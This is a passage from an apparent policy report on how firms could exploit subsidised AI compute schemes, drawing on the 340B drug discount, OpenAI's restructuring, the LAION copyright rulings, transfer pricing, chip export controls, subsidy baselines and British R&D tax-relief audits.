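The 340B programme is a closer match for discounted compute, because the benefit is a low price on something the buyer can use for anyone. Since 1992, drug companies have had to sell outpatient drugs at a discount to hospitals that treat many poor patients, as a condition of having their drugs covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for poor Americans. The hospital can then charge insurers the ordinary price and keep the difference. Most of these hospitals are nonprofit or public.

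The discount is tied to the hospital rather than the patient, so if a qualifying hospital buys a cancer clinic in a rich suburb and registers it as part of the hospital, the clinic can get the low price too. In 2022 the New York Times described a hospital in a poor part of Richmond, Virginia, that could buy a vial of one cancer drug for $3,444 and charge a private insurer $25,425. The hospital's owner, the nonprofit chain Bon Secours, had opened clinics in wealthier neighbourhoods under the hospital's eligibility while cutting services at the hospital itself. Bon Secours disputed the newspaper's account of its motives.

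To check whether this was a pattern, Conti and Bach (2014), in *The 340B Drug Discount Program*, matched 960 hospitals and 3,964 affiliated clinics to census data on the surrounding communities. Clinics registered since 2004 were in richer and better-insured communities than those registered earlier. This is consistent with hospitals expanding towards profitable patients, though hospitals outside the programme also bought suburban clinics in those years.

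Desai and McWilliams (2018) dealt with that problem in *Consequences of the 340B Drug Pricing Program*. A general hospital qualifies if an index of its low-income patients is above 11.75%. Hospitals just above and just below this threshold should be similar, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the programme.

Hospitals just above the eligibility line had 2.3 more cancer and blood specialists working in facilities they owned, which brought the total to more than three times the number expected without the programme. They billed Medicare, the public insurance for older people, for 90% more injected or infused drugs in that specialty. Desai and McWilliams found no sign that the money had gone to care for the poor. Low-income patients made up a smaller share of the eligible hospitals' cancer patients, and there was no significant difference in the hospitals' safety-net services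 or in death rates among poor people nearby.

The evidence is strongest for cancer care. For rheumatology, which also uses expensive infused drugs, the differences were too uncertain to support a conclusion. The method also provides little evidence about hospitals far above the cutoff, which treat the largest number of poor patients and may use the money differently. Hospitals also say that Congress meant them to earn money from the discount and spend it as they saw fit.

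More recent work suggests that the drift has continued. Many hospitals also fill discounted prescriptions through outside pharmacies, and Lin, Li, Doshi and colleagues (2022) found that the share of these pharmacies in poor neighbourhoods shrank between 2011 and 2019. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2025 that purchases under the programme grew from $6.6 billion in 2010 to $43.9 billion in 2021. It attributed part of the growth to hospitals acquiring clinics, and other parts to wider eligibility and rising drug spending.

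None of this required a false statement, because the hospitals had the status they claimed, and so did their clinics once registered. A university or safety institute with discounted compute could do the same if it were allowed to add partners and projects without losing the discount. Attaching the discount to each project and making each new partner qualify separately would prevent this, but it would also require judging projects, which a status test was supposed to avoid.

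### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, so it would have qualified easily for a nonprofit tier. Emails made public through litigation suggest that it had access to unusually cheap compute, though not through any public scheme. In 2016 Microsoft offered to supply $60 million of computing for $10 million, and wanted publicity and advice on its cloud in return.

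In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The subsidiary's first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The company said that it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing and talented staff, and that no existing structure let it raise the money while protecting its mission. This explanation is believable, because the nonprofit had raised only about $130 million in donations, less than a single frontier training run now costs.

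By the end of 2024, OpenAI wanted a more ordinary structure. It said it had to raise more money than it had imagined and that investors putting in that much wanted conventional shares. Under its first plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. Former employees, Nobel laureates and legal scholars objected in an April 2025 open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. They argued that donors and the public had been promised that a charity would control the technology, and that no payment to the charity could make up for losing that control. The following month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

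The final version took effect in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change after OpenAI accepted conditions, including a requirement that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

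Critics doubted that the foundation's control of the company would mean much. The consumer group Public Citizen argued that the foundation would continue to serve the company, instead of the company serving the foundation. The two boards had almost the same members at the time, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly have been overseeing themselves. OpenAI responds that the foundation has real legal powers and a stake then worth about $130 billion, which makes it one of the richest charities in the world.

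No one has shown that OpenAI chose any of these structures to get cheaper compute, and its need for capital is enough to explain them. The history matters for a compute tier because OpenAI went from clearly eligible to clearly commercial in stages, each for a legitimate reason. A scheme that checked nonprofit status only once, in 2016, would have kept subsidising it for years.

The 2025 structure also shows why the choice of common-control rule matters. A 50% ownership test would treat the foundation and the company as unrelated, since the foundation holds about a quarter of the shares. The foundation could then buy discounted compute, nominally for its own research, and the company could use the results. A control test would treat them as related because the foundation has the power to appoint the company's directors. The control test is clearly better for a nonprofit tier, though it would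 also disadvantage an honest foundation with its own independent research programme.

### The LAION rulings

LAION is a small German nonprofit that publishes datasets for training AI. Its best-known dataset contains about 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a description of the image, and anyone can download it for free. Stability AI, a company that helped fund the work, used it to train the commercial image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022, the writer Andy Baio called this kind of arrangement "data laundering" because a nonprofit collects material under the lenient rules for research and a company then builds a product on it.

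German courts have considered a version of this complaint. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION for copying one of his pictures to check that it matched its description. German copyright law lets research organisations copy works for automated analysis if they pursue non-commercial purposes. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court decided that LAION qualified. The court held that building a dataset counts as research, even though other people make the discoveries later. It also held that LAION's purpose was non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away, even though companies used it too.

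Under an exception for research bodies that serve as a front, an organisation loses the privilege if a company it works with both has a decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with Stability AI, but the court found he had shown neither. The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected his appeal in December 2025. It accepted the research argument and also relied on a general exception for automated analysis that is open to businesses, because the picture agency's ban on copying was not machine-readable. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

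The German exception would suit a compute tier better than nonprofit status alone. An institute funded almost entirely by one developer could still get the discount if it published everything to everyone at the same time. Any institute that let its sponsor choose the projects and see the results six months early would be ineligible. Officials can use contracts and publication dates to check who chooses the projects and who sees the results first, without judging anyone's intent.

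The rule would need two changes. First, it should require a developer or institute that wants a discount to produce its contracts, because Kneschke had to prove a relationship between two organisations whose private contracts he had little chance of seeing. Second, it should account for the fact that equal access to a result does not mean equal benefit. A free dataset of billions of images is worth most to whoever already has thousands of chips. If a developer paid an institute to publish the dataset or base model that its next product needed, it could give up its head start, comply with the rule, and still get most of what it wanted at the research price.

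## Internal prices and moving workloads between tiers

A group of companies can follow every rule on ownership and sponsorship and still decide what its members charge one another. If one member qualifies for subsidised compute and another sells compute, the price the seller charges the qualifying member determines the size of the subsidy.

### The arm's-length test

A transfer price is what one part of a group charges another. It determines which company reports the profit, and often in which country. It doesn't change the group's total profit before tax, because one company receives whatever the other pays.

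Suppose a corporate group makes a machine for $60 in a country with a 30% profit tax and sells it for $100 through a subsidiary in a country with a 10% profit tax. If the factory charges the subsidiary $90, the group pays $9 in tax in the first country and $1 in the second. If the factory charges $65, the group pays $1.50 in the first and $3.50 in the second. The lower internal price cuts the total tax from $10 to $5, although the customer still pays $100.

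Tax authorities respond by asking what unrelated companies would have charged each other, known as the arm's-length price. The U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) traces the history of the American standard. In 1928 Congress let the Treasury reallocate income among businesses under common control to prevent tax evasion or clearly reflect each business's income. Treasury regulations added the arm's-length standard a few years later.

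The test is simplest when the company, or a similar one, sells the same thing to unrelated buyers. Otherwise officials might add a normal markup to the seller's costs, or forecast what an asset will earn and calculate a price from that forecast. Patents, software and brands are the hardest to price because companies rarely sell comparable ones. In 1986 Congress added a requirement that the price of such intangible property be "commensurate with the income" it produces.

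### A cloud business that bills its own laboratory

Suppose a group owns both a cloud business and an AI laboratory. The laboratory has an affiliate that does only safety research, and a government pays 40% of the affiliate's compute bill. The affiliate needs compute that costs the cloud business $100 million to supply.

| | Cloud business bills at cost | Cloud business adds a markup |
|---|---|---|
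| Affiliate's bill | $100 million | $150 million |
| Subsidy at 40% | $40 million | $60 million |
| Cloud business's profit | $0 | $50 million |
| Group's cost after subsidy | $60 million | $40 million |

The higher bill gains the group $20 million without any change in the work. The group pays the $50 million markup to itself and receives 40% of that amount from the government. If the bill were $250 million, the subsidy would cover the whole cost of the compute.

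This incentive is much stronger than the usual one in tax planning. For example, moving $50 million of profit from a country that taxes at 21% to one that taxes at 15% saves $3 million.

The $150 million bill may still be a fair price. If the cloud business charges outside customers that much for the same service, the bill passes the arm's-length test. An independent laboratory would pay $150 million and receive $60 million, so giving the affiliate less could put it at a disadvantage. That depends on what else the cloud business could have done with the chips. If it turned away a customer who would have paid $150 million, the group gave up $150 million to do the research. If the chips would have stood idle, the group gave up at most $100 million, and taxpayers are subsidizing a markup that cost the group nothing.

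A government could avoid the problem by treating the group as one claimant and paying 40% of what the compute cost the group. Canada bans claims for a group's own compute. Such a ban is easy to enforce, but under a safety tier it would exclude a cloud company's safety team from the discount on the chips the team already uses.

### Buying cheaply and passing the compute on

The group can also profit from an internal price that is too low. Suppose an outside cloud company charges the affiliate $60 million for compute that ordinarily sells for $100 million, and the government pays the cloud company the difference. The affiliate needs only 30% of this compute and passes the rest to the group's product team for the $42 million it paid. The product team saves $28 million compared with the ordinary price.

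An official applying the arm's-length test would conclude that the product team should have paid $70 million. Correcting the price wouldn't recover the subsidy, because the product team would pay $28 million more, the affiliate would make a $28 million profit, and the group would be as well off as before. The official can use the test to decide which company should report the gain, but only a ban on passing the compute on or a duty to repay the discount would remove it.

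A ban on resale is hard to apply if the affiliate passes on something it made with the compute instead of the chip time itself. The affiliate could use the cheap chips to generate training data or train a model, then license the result to the product team for a small fee. The official would then have to price an intangible asset, which is the hardest part of transfer pricing.

### How often companies bend internal prices

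Some of the best direct evidence comes from French exports of physical goods. *Knocking on Tax Haven's Door* (Davies, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared the prices that French firms charged their own affiliates with the prices they charged unrelated buyers. It examined how each firm's two prices for a product varied by country, allowing for other influences on price such as customers' incomes, distance and tariffs.

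Davies, Martin and colleagues found no evidence of tax avoidance outside tax havens. In the working-paper version (2014), which gives more detail on the 1999 data, they estimated that internal prices for exports to ten havens averaged about 11% below arm's-length prices, and that France lost about 1% of its corporate tax revenue as a result. About 25 firms accounted for half of the internal exports to those havens, and 450 firms accounted for more than 90%.

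Very few groups own both a large cloud business and a frontier laboratory. That concentration makes a compute tier easier to enforce, because an agency could examine all their internal contracts.

The working paper also explains why most firms left small tax differences alone. In its model, a firm that departs from the arm's-length price pays a fixed cost, such as hiring advisers, plus a cost that rises faster and faster as the price gap widens. The second cost could represent accountants' work or expected fines. A simple version for compute, with the rising cost proportional to the square of the overcharge, is:

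net gain = s · V · x − c · x² − F

Here, s is the subsidy rate, V is the number of GPU-hours, x is the overcharge per hour, c measures how hard the overcharge is to defend, and F is the fixed cost. The best overcharge for the group is x = sV ÷ (2c).

In the example, the $100 million could be 50 million GPU-hours at $2 each. Assume c is 10 million and F is $1 million. With a 40% subsidy, the group does best by adding $1 an hour, which produces the $150 million bill. It collects an extra $20 million, spends $11 million defending the price and keeps $9 million. With a 10% subsidy, the best overcharge is 25 cents an hour. That would bring in $1.25 million but cost about $1.6 million to defend, so the group doesn't overcharge.

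The invented values of c and F determine the point at which the group stops overcharging, but they don't affect the overall pattern. As long as the group overcharges, halving the subsidy rate cuts the extra money it collects by three-quarters, because it overcharges less and receives less for each dollar of overcharge. Groups that buy more hours also overcharge more per hour, since the model assumes that the cost of defending a price depends on the size of the gap, not the number of hours sold. That assumption may be wrong for frontier developers, whose bills are large enough to attract attention by themselves.

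Global estimates of profit shifting are far larger than the French one, partly because they include much more than mispriced goods. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that multinationals shift 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens. They compared the ratio of profits to wages at foreign-owned and local firms. In Ireland, foreign-owned firms reported about $8 of profit for every dollar of wages, while local firms reported about 50 cents. They assumed that the two ratios would be equal without profit shifting, so they counted the difference, about $7.50 per dollar of wages, as shifted.

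*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, an update by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, estimates shifted profits at $1,038 billion in 2023, or 34% of foreign profits, compared with $616 billion in 2015. The total includes interest on loans within groups and the profits from moving patents, algorithms and trademarks to havens. It depends heavily on the assumption about wages, although the original study found that differences in capital, industry and research spending did not explain the gap.

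The changes since 2015 may be more useful than the total for designing a compute tier. The share of foreign profits that American multinationals shifted fell from more than 50% in 2018 to 41% in 2023, after the United States had cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and added rules against shifting. For multinationals from other countries, the share rose from 27% to 31%. Countries that cut their tax rates tended to lose relatively less revenue to profit shifting, though Gidron and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. They also cite research finding that stricter enforcement of transfer prices mainly produced more work for tax professionals. This suggests that a government worried about internal compute prices should consider a smaller discount before it hires more price examiners.

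### Facebook's Irish subsidiary

The Facebook case shows how far apart two valuations can be when there is no market price. In September 2010, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to develop its technology jointly with its Irish subsidiary. The American company kept the rights for the United States and Canada, and the subsidiary got the rights everywhere else. The subsidiary had to pay for the existing technology, user and advertiser relationships, and use of the brand. A low price would leave more of the later profits in Ireland.

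| Who made the estimate | Value in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Facebook, for its tax return | $6.3 billion |
| Facebook's main expert, opening report | $8.619 billion |
| The same expert, rebuttal report | $7.985 billion |
| The same expert, at trial | $5.915 billion |
| The IRS's expert | $19.945 billion |
| The court, provisionally | $7.786 billion |

Both sides' experts forecast the business's income and converted it into a value in 2010 money. Small choices in this calculation change the result a lot. Income of $1 billion received ten years from now is worth about $320 million today at a discount rate of 12% a year, but about $200 million at the court's rate of 17.7%.

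The IRS and Facebook also disagreed about how much the Irish subsidiary should earn for selling advertisements. The IRS's expert proposed a markup of 8% on its costs. Facebook's expert proposed a commission of 21.3% of revenue, based on what Facebook paid outside resellers. The court found that the resellers did a different job from Facebook's own sales staff. It settled on a 13.9% markup, taken from advertising and marketing companies, as the less flawed option. The judge wrote that the court had treated the experts' testimony with great skepticism to compensate for their advocacy.

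The court calculated its figure by putting its own inputs into the IRS expert's model, whose inner workings it admitted it did not understand in detail. The result was much closer to Facebook's figure than to the IRS's. But the court upheld the regulations that Facebook had challenged, and Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court* reported the decision as a defeat for the company. The immediate tax bill was $1.73 million, but up to $9 billion was at stake if the IRS's position carried over to later years.

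The $7.786 billion is not final, because the court left that calculation to the two sides. In October 2025 they were still accusing each other of misreading the decision, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta, IRS Spar Over Proposed Transfer Pricing Models in Tax Case* (2025).

By then the IRS had sent Meta a new demand over the same arrangement, for $16 billion in tax and penalties for 2017–2019, according to TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025). This time the IRS is using periodic adjustments, which let it revise the price of an intangible asset based on the profits the asset later produced. Meta is challenging the regulations behind the claim, and Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill* reports that the IRS was still defending them in September 2026.

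Periodic adjustments to the internal price could help a compute tier when an eligible affiliate transfers a model to the product team. The model's value may be unknown on the day of the transfer, but its sales two years later would be a reasonable guide. A developer would object that it might then owe money because good luck or its own later improvements raised those sales. A simpler rule, already discussed for base models, would require the developer to repay the discount when the model goes on sale.

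### Whether compute is easier to price

Compute should be easier to value than Facebook's technology. Many companies rent the same chip models to customers they have no connection with, so an official can look up prices instead of forecasting a decade of income. Rental contracts are also short by comparison, and an error in one year's price needn't affect the next year's.

But compute has no single market price. A customer pays more per hour for a chip it can give up after an hour than for one reserved for three years. Fast connections between thousands of chips cost extra, and large buyers negotiate private discounts. In the example, the same 50 million GPU-hours might cost $175 million at the posted hourly price, $150 million on a one-year contract and $115 million on a three-year contract for a whole building. A group that could defend any of these prices would choose the first and collect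 $24 million more in subsidy than under the third.

An official could reject the posted hourly price as a comparison, using the Tax Court's reasoning about the resellers. An affiliate that uses a whole building for three years doesn't buy the same service as a customer who rents eight chips for an afternoon. The right comparison is with another laboratory's contract for a similar cluster, but there are few such contracts and most are secret. Some are also between companies with other ties. If a cloud company owns part of the laboratory it supplies, the price of compute may reflect what the cloud company paid for its shares.

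Custom chips that a company uses only internally have no rental price. The official would have to start from costs, which depend on accounting choices. A $30,000 chip costs $10,000 a year if the company spreads the price over three years and $5,000 if it spreads it over six. A company could have reason to use the longer period in its reports to investors and the shorter one in its subsidy claim, so the government should require the same period in both.

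Even so, the disagreements would probably be narrower than in the Facebook case, where the IRS's valuation was more than three times Facebook's. The government could narrow them further by ignoring the bill and paying a fixed amount per hour for each model of chip, such as 80 cents in the example, which is 40% of the $2 cost. The group would then gain nothing by raising its internal price. But it could still exaggerate the number of eligible hours, and the government would have to revise the rates as chip prices fell.

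### Moving work across borders

Companies can also move the computation itself. The clearest recent case involves Chinese AI laboratories and US export controls. The controls have no discount tier, but they create two classes of access, because companies headquartered in China need a US licence for advanced chips that companies elsewhere can often buy without one.

For several years, US chip controls dealt mainly with where chips went and who received them. A Chinese laboratory could rent chips in another country's data center and use them over the internet. This was generally lawful, and the chips never entered China. The laboratory got the computation it wanted, even though the US government had meant the controls to limit what such laboratories could do.

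Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies raised a different issue. Since 2023, the licence requirement had covered chips for any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on chip sales worldwide. This led to the question of whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get advanced Nvidia chips without the required licences (Quartz, 2026). In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the older requirement had applied throughout, wherever the subsidiary was.

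Regulators took longer to bring remote users under the rules. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made applicants for some chip licences list remote users with Chinese parent companies and required the buyers to screen their customers. A broader rule followed in November, which BIS (2026) said would keep companies from circumventing the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

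The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the US.

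Over about three years, the government extended its test from the buyer's location and ownership to the identity of the remote user. A compute tier would probably need to test the user from the start. If a country made compute cheap in its own data centers, developers anywhere could send work there. If it charged extra for training more capable models, its developers could train abroad and bring home only the finished model's files. To prevent this, the government would have to apply the charge to any model sold in the country, wherever it was trained.

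The comparison has limits. Chinese laboratories were trying to get chips they couldn't easily obtain at home, which is a much stronger motive than a 40% discount. The export rule also depends on who the user is, so officials can apply it without knowing what the computation was for, whereas a purpose-based tier would require them to know both.

### When every report is true

Displacement means using a subsidy for work that the developer would have done anyway, which frees its own money for something else. The hypothetical developer from earlier, with its $10 billion compute bill, saves $200 million through the 40% discount on its $500 million of real safety research. If it spends the savings on product training, its safety compute stays the same and its product compute rises by about 2%. The developer hasn't relabeled anything, and a perfect audit would confirm that all $500 million went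 to safety research.

Free machine time has the same effect, because a company that gets time on a public supercomputer for its research can use its own chips for commercial work instead. This may be acceptable for a small company if the government's aim is to help it survive, but it is harder to defend for a frontier developer. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, extra performance can reduce safety, so a safety subsidy could do harm if the developer shifts an equal amount of its own resources from safety to performance.

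Most subsidies probably produce some mixture of new work and displacement. The Chinese tax cut for high-tech firms raised real research by 16.4% at the median firm. If the safety discount did the same, the developer would increase its safety compute from $500 million to $582 million. The government would pay 40% of the whole amount, or $233 million, for $82 million of additional research. (The Chinese programme was a different kind of subsidy, so 16.4% is only a placeholder.)

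Under a baseline rule, the government pays only for spending above a set level. With a correct baseline of $500 million, it would pay 40% of $82 million, or $33 million, for the same increase. The developer's incentive to do more is nearly unchanged, because each additional dollar of safety compute still gets the full discount. This is a large improvement, but the government has to know what the developer would have spent without the subsidy.

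### Choosing a baseline

The previous year's spending is the obvious choice, and the 25% credit proposal for AI security research uses it as a condition. Developers can game it by changing when they do the work. Suppose a developer would ordinarily spend $500 million a year on safety compute. It instead spends $300 million in the first and third years and $700 million in the second and fourth. The four-year total is still $2 billion.

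| Baseline | Subsidy over four years at 40% of spending above the baseline |
|---|---|
| Previous year's spending | $320 million |
| Average of the previous three years | $213 million |
| Fixed at $500 million a year | $160 million |
| Fixed at $500 million a year, with shortfalls carried forward | $0 |

With steady spending, the developer would get nothing under any of these rules. Alternating would leave researchers short of chips every other year, but $320 million could make that worthwhile. Carrying shortfalls forward removes the gain because the developer has to make up the missing $200 million before it gets any subsidy.

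A baseline that follows recent spending also weakens the incentive for honest developers. Suppose a developer that already increases its safety compute every year spends an extra $50 million on it once. It gets $20 million more this year, but its baseline next year is $50 million higher, so it gets $20 million less then. It has gained only the use of that $20 million for a year. A fixed baseline avoids this problem.

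But a fixed baseline soon becomes too low in a fast-growing industry. If the developer's total compute doubles to $20 billion and safety research keeps its 5% share, safety compute rises to $1 billion. The government would pay $200 million for growth that would have happened anyway. It could instead set the baseline at 5% of total compute, so that only safety spending above that share earned a subsidy. The developer would then have a reason to make its total look small. If it moved $5 billion of product training to a company outside the calculation, the baseline would fall to $750 million and the subsidy would be $100 million. A common-control rule would block the simplest version of this, along with the use of new subsidiaries that have no past spending.

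Developers could also prepare before the scheme begins. A developer that expected a subsidy could report only $300 million of its $500 million in safety research in the base year, then report all $500 million in later years. It would collect $80 million every year, and each later claim would be true. A rule like the US research credit's, which makes companies count base-year and current spending the same way, would help. The government should also choose base years from before it announced the scheme, when developers had no discount to prepare for.

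The baseline should be measured in chip-hours, adjusted for the speed of each chip, rather than in dollars. Otherwise, the group with the cloud business could use its internal price to game the baseline. If its affiliate's baseline were $100 million, the cloud business could raise the bill to $150 million without supplying any more compute. The affiliate's spending would appear to have grown by half, and the group would still collect its $20 million.

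## What audits, paperwork and penalties can achieve

Caps, baselines and common-control rules all rely on developers' own reports, so someone has to check those reports. The best evidence on how much checking achieves comes from Britain, where the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), audited research relief claims at random and found that it had badly underestimated how many were wrong. It has continued the random audits while the rules have tightened.

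### The British random audits

A British company can claim R&D tax relief for a project that seeks an advance in science or technology and has to overcome an uncertainty that a professional in the field could not easily resolve. Until April 2024, small and medium-sized companies had their own scheme, and a less generous one was mainly for large companies.

HMRC first estimated error and fraud for 2020–21 at 3.6% of the relief, or £336 million. After its compliance officers fully audited a random sample of 500 claims from smaller companies, HMRC (2023) raised the estimate to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion.

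Ordinary checks could not have produced that figure, because a tax authority aims them at claims that look suspicious. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) reports that 77% of ordinary checks in 2023–24 led to a correction. That rate reflects how well HMRC picks its targets, so it can't be used to estimate how many unsuspected claims are wrong. A random audit covers those claims too, and it can be fairly small. With 500 claims, the margin of error for the share that are wrong is about four percentage points either way. The margin for the money wrongly claimed is wider, because a few large claims account for much of the money.

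HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives the newest estimates, from 2022–23 onwards.

| Year | All relief | Small-company scheme | Other scheme | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21, first estimate | 3.6% | 5.5% | 0.9% | Older method |
| 2020–21, revised | 16.7% | 24.4% | 3.6% | Random audit |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | 25.8% | 4.6% | Random audit |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | 14.7% | 3.3% | Random audit |
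| 2023–24 | 6.4% | 11.1% | 3.2% | Random audit, plus reviews of large companies |
| 2024–25 | 5.3% | 11.0% | 3.1% | Projection |
| 2025–26 | 5.3% | 11.0% | 4.4% | Projection |

About half of small companies' claims for 2021–22 were partly or wholly wrong. In 30% of claims the company had done no qualifying research, and in another 21% it had done some but claimed too much. HMRC gives the example of a restaurant whose adviser persuades it that developing recipes counts as research. The restaurant receives £4,000 and pays the adviser £1,600. A year later it has to repay the £4,000 with interest, so it would have been better off not claiming.

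HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of the claims it audited. But it calls a claim fraudulent only if it has evidence that the claimant deliberately misrepresented the facts. So a director who knew the work didn't qualify, but left no evidence of it, would count as mistaken.

Bigger claims were more accurate. Among claims for more than £1 million of research spending, 75% were entirely correct and about 12% of the value was wrong. For claims of £50,000 to £75,000, 53% of the value was wrong. The error rates for small claims may be somewhat inflated, because some companies reportedly abandoned valid claims that would have cost too much to defend. HMRC records those as errors, according to ICAEW's *HMRC* (2023), an article from a British accountancy body.

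### What Britain changed

The government and HMRC tightened the system in several steps.

| Change | Start |
|---|---|
| New claimants, and those returning after a long gap, must give notice within six months of the end of the accounting period | Accounting periods from April 2023 |
| Every claim must be digital, describe the research projects, and name any adviser and a responsible company officer | August 2023 |
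| Companies can no longer sign over their right to the payment | November 2023 |
| Companies can no longer have the payment sent to an adviser, with limited exceptions | April 2024 |
| HMRC's research compliance staff grow from about 100 to over 500 | Between 2020–21 and October 2024 |

Before the project description became compulsory, about half of claimants sent no supporting information. The limits on payments dealt with claims that used a bank account belonging to someone other than the claimant, as did more than 90% of the claims that were fraudulent or had some markers of fraud.

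The government also cut the rate of relief for small companies in April 2023, partly because it expected a less generous scheme to attract fewer false claims.

### How much the reforms achieved

The estimated rate for 2023–24 is just over a third of the rate two years earlier. In the random audit used for the estimate, HMRC found something wrong in 109 (33%) of the 334 claims it had finished reviewing, compared with 51% for 2021–22.

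The companies in that audit filed their claims between November 2023 and February 2024, when they already had to describe their projects and name an officer. But the claims covered accounting periods that ended in 2022–23, so the lower rates of relief and the advance notice did not yet apply, and companies could still direct payments to an adviser. The form and the extra inspectors therefore probably explain most of the improvement.

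Changes of method explain some of the fall. HMRC included more high-value claims in this sample, which were more often entirely correct in the earlier audits, so the 33% and the 51% aren't strictly comparable. From 2022–23 it also began counting only spending that belonged to the year in question, as ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025* explains. For large companies, it replaced an estimate based on assumptions with desk reviews of 106 claims, which raised their estimated error rate from 0.8% to 1.3%. HMRC puts the 2023–24 figure between 3.8% and 11.1%. Even the top of that range is well below 17.6%, so most of the improvement is probably real.

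The further fall to 5.3% is only a projection, and it comes mainly from a change in the mix of claims. HMRC expects the error rate within each scheme to be almost the same in 2024–25 as the year before, but less of the money goes through the small-company scheme and its successor, where errors are most common. Results from random audits of the 2025–26 claims will probably not appear until the accounts for 2028–29.

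The number of claims has also more than halved. Companies made 87,180 claims for 2020–21 (Leyton, *An examination of 2025's R&D Tax Credit Statistics*) and an estimated 40,325 for 2024–25 (Ingham, 2026, *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent as SME claims drop*). Total relief still rose, to £8.2 billion, because large claims grew. HMRC believes the new form was a key reason for the latest drop in claims.

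Many of the missing claims were probably bad. In 2022–23, the total value claimed fell most among claims for under £20,000 of spending, and it fell sharply in hospitality, where HMRC expects little research. First-time claimants had the worst record, with 64% of the value of their claims wrong in the 2021–22 audit. *R&D Tax Relief* (Jones, 2025) reports that their number fell by 59% in the statistics published in 2025.

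Some valid claims disappeared too, though nobody has measured how many. *Six in ten firms cut R&D spending after HMRC fraud crackdown* (Ingham, 2026) describes a survey of more than 250 finance chiefs at smaller companies that do research. Nearly a quarter had decided not to submit a claim, and 30% had borrowed to cover delayed payments. The government replied that the survey covered a tiny fraction of small companies. It was also the work of an advisory firm, RCK Partners, and can't easily separate the effect of tougher checks from that of the lower rates. Still, a company with a modest, valid claim could plausibly decide that the money wasn't worth a long enquiry.

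A compute tier for start-ups could put off honest applicants in the same way. The form would hardly burden a frontier developer, whether or not its claim was honest, but it could create a record. If the developer has to describe a training run before it starts, name the executive responsible and say what it would have trained without the safety work, an auditor can later compare those statements with what happened.

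### When a false claim pays

Suppose a false claim saves a developer an amount s. The government catches it with probability p, and the developer then has to repay s and pay a fine of f times s. With probability 1 − p the developer keeps s, and with probability p it ends up losing the fine. Its expected gain is:

(1 − p)s − pfs = s[1 − p(1 + f)]

On average, a false claim is profitable whenever p, the chance of being caught, is below 1 ÷ (1 + f), where f is the fine as a multiple of the saving. With a fine of twice the saving, the government has to catch more than a third of false claims to make them unprofitable. With no fine, it would have to catch all of them, because a developer that only has to repay the saving can't end up worse off than if it had been honest.

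HMRC checked 17% of claims in 2023–24, up from 10% the year before. If the developer with the $10 billion compute bill faced the same odds and a fine of twice the saving, its $400 million exaggeration would still be worth $400 million × (1 − 0.17 × 3), or $196 million on average.

| Chance of being caught | Repayment only | Fine equal to the saving | Fine of twice the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | $332 million | $264 million | $196 million |
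| 50% | $200 million | $0 | −$200 million |
| 90% | $40 million | −$320 million | −$680 million |

A fine of twice the saving is an assumption, and it is harsher than the penalties in the Swedish mining cases, which came to about 12% of the corrected tax. HMRC charges a penalty only when the claimant was careless or acted deliberately.

But 17% is the share of all claims that HMRC checked, and its inspectors don't choose claims at random. They checked 9,700 of about 61,000 claims and, at the 77% correction rate, corrected roughly 7,500. If between a third and a half of all claims were wrong, HMRC caught about 24% to 37% of the wrong ones. With a 30% chance of being caught, the developer's expected gain would fall to $40 million.

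Reopening old claims makes a bigger difference. When HMRC finds an error, it also considers the company's earlier claims, within time limits that depend on the behaviour that led to the error. Suppose the developer makes the same false claim every year for five years, with a 17% chance of being caught each year, and that getting caught once exposes all its earlier false claims and ends the practice. It has about a 39% chance of avoiding detection for all five years and keeping $2 billion. On average, though, it loses about $490 million, because a late discovery brings repayments and fines for several years at once. A government that can't afford many audits could still do a lot to deter false claims by keeping old years open.

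The formula leaves out legal costs, damage to the company's reputation and the risk of prison for executives. These would deter some developers even if the odds of being caught were much lower. They matter less when the developer can plausibly call the claim a mistake.

### Large companies and full audits

Frontier developers wouldn't face the 17% rate, because it excludes claims that HMRC's large-business teams handle. About 2,000 of Britain's largest businesses each have their own compliance manager at HMRC. Officials review every research claim from these companies and choose some for a detailed check. HMRC also encourages the companies to raise any serious doubts about a claim before they file it.

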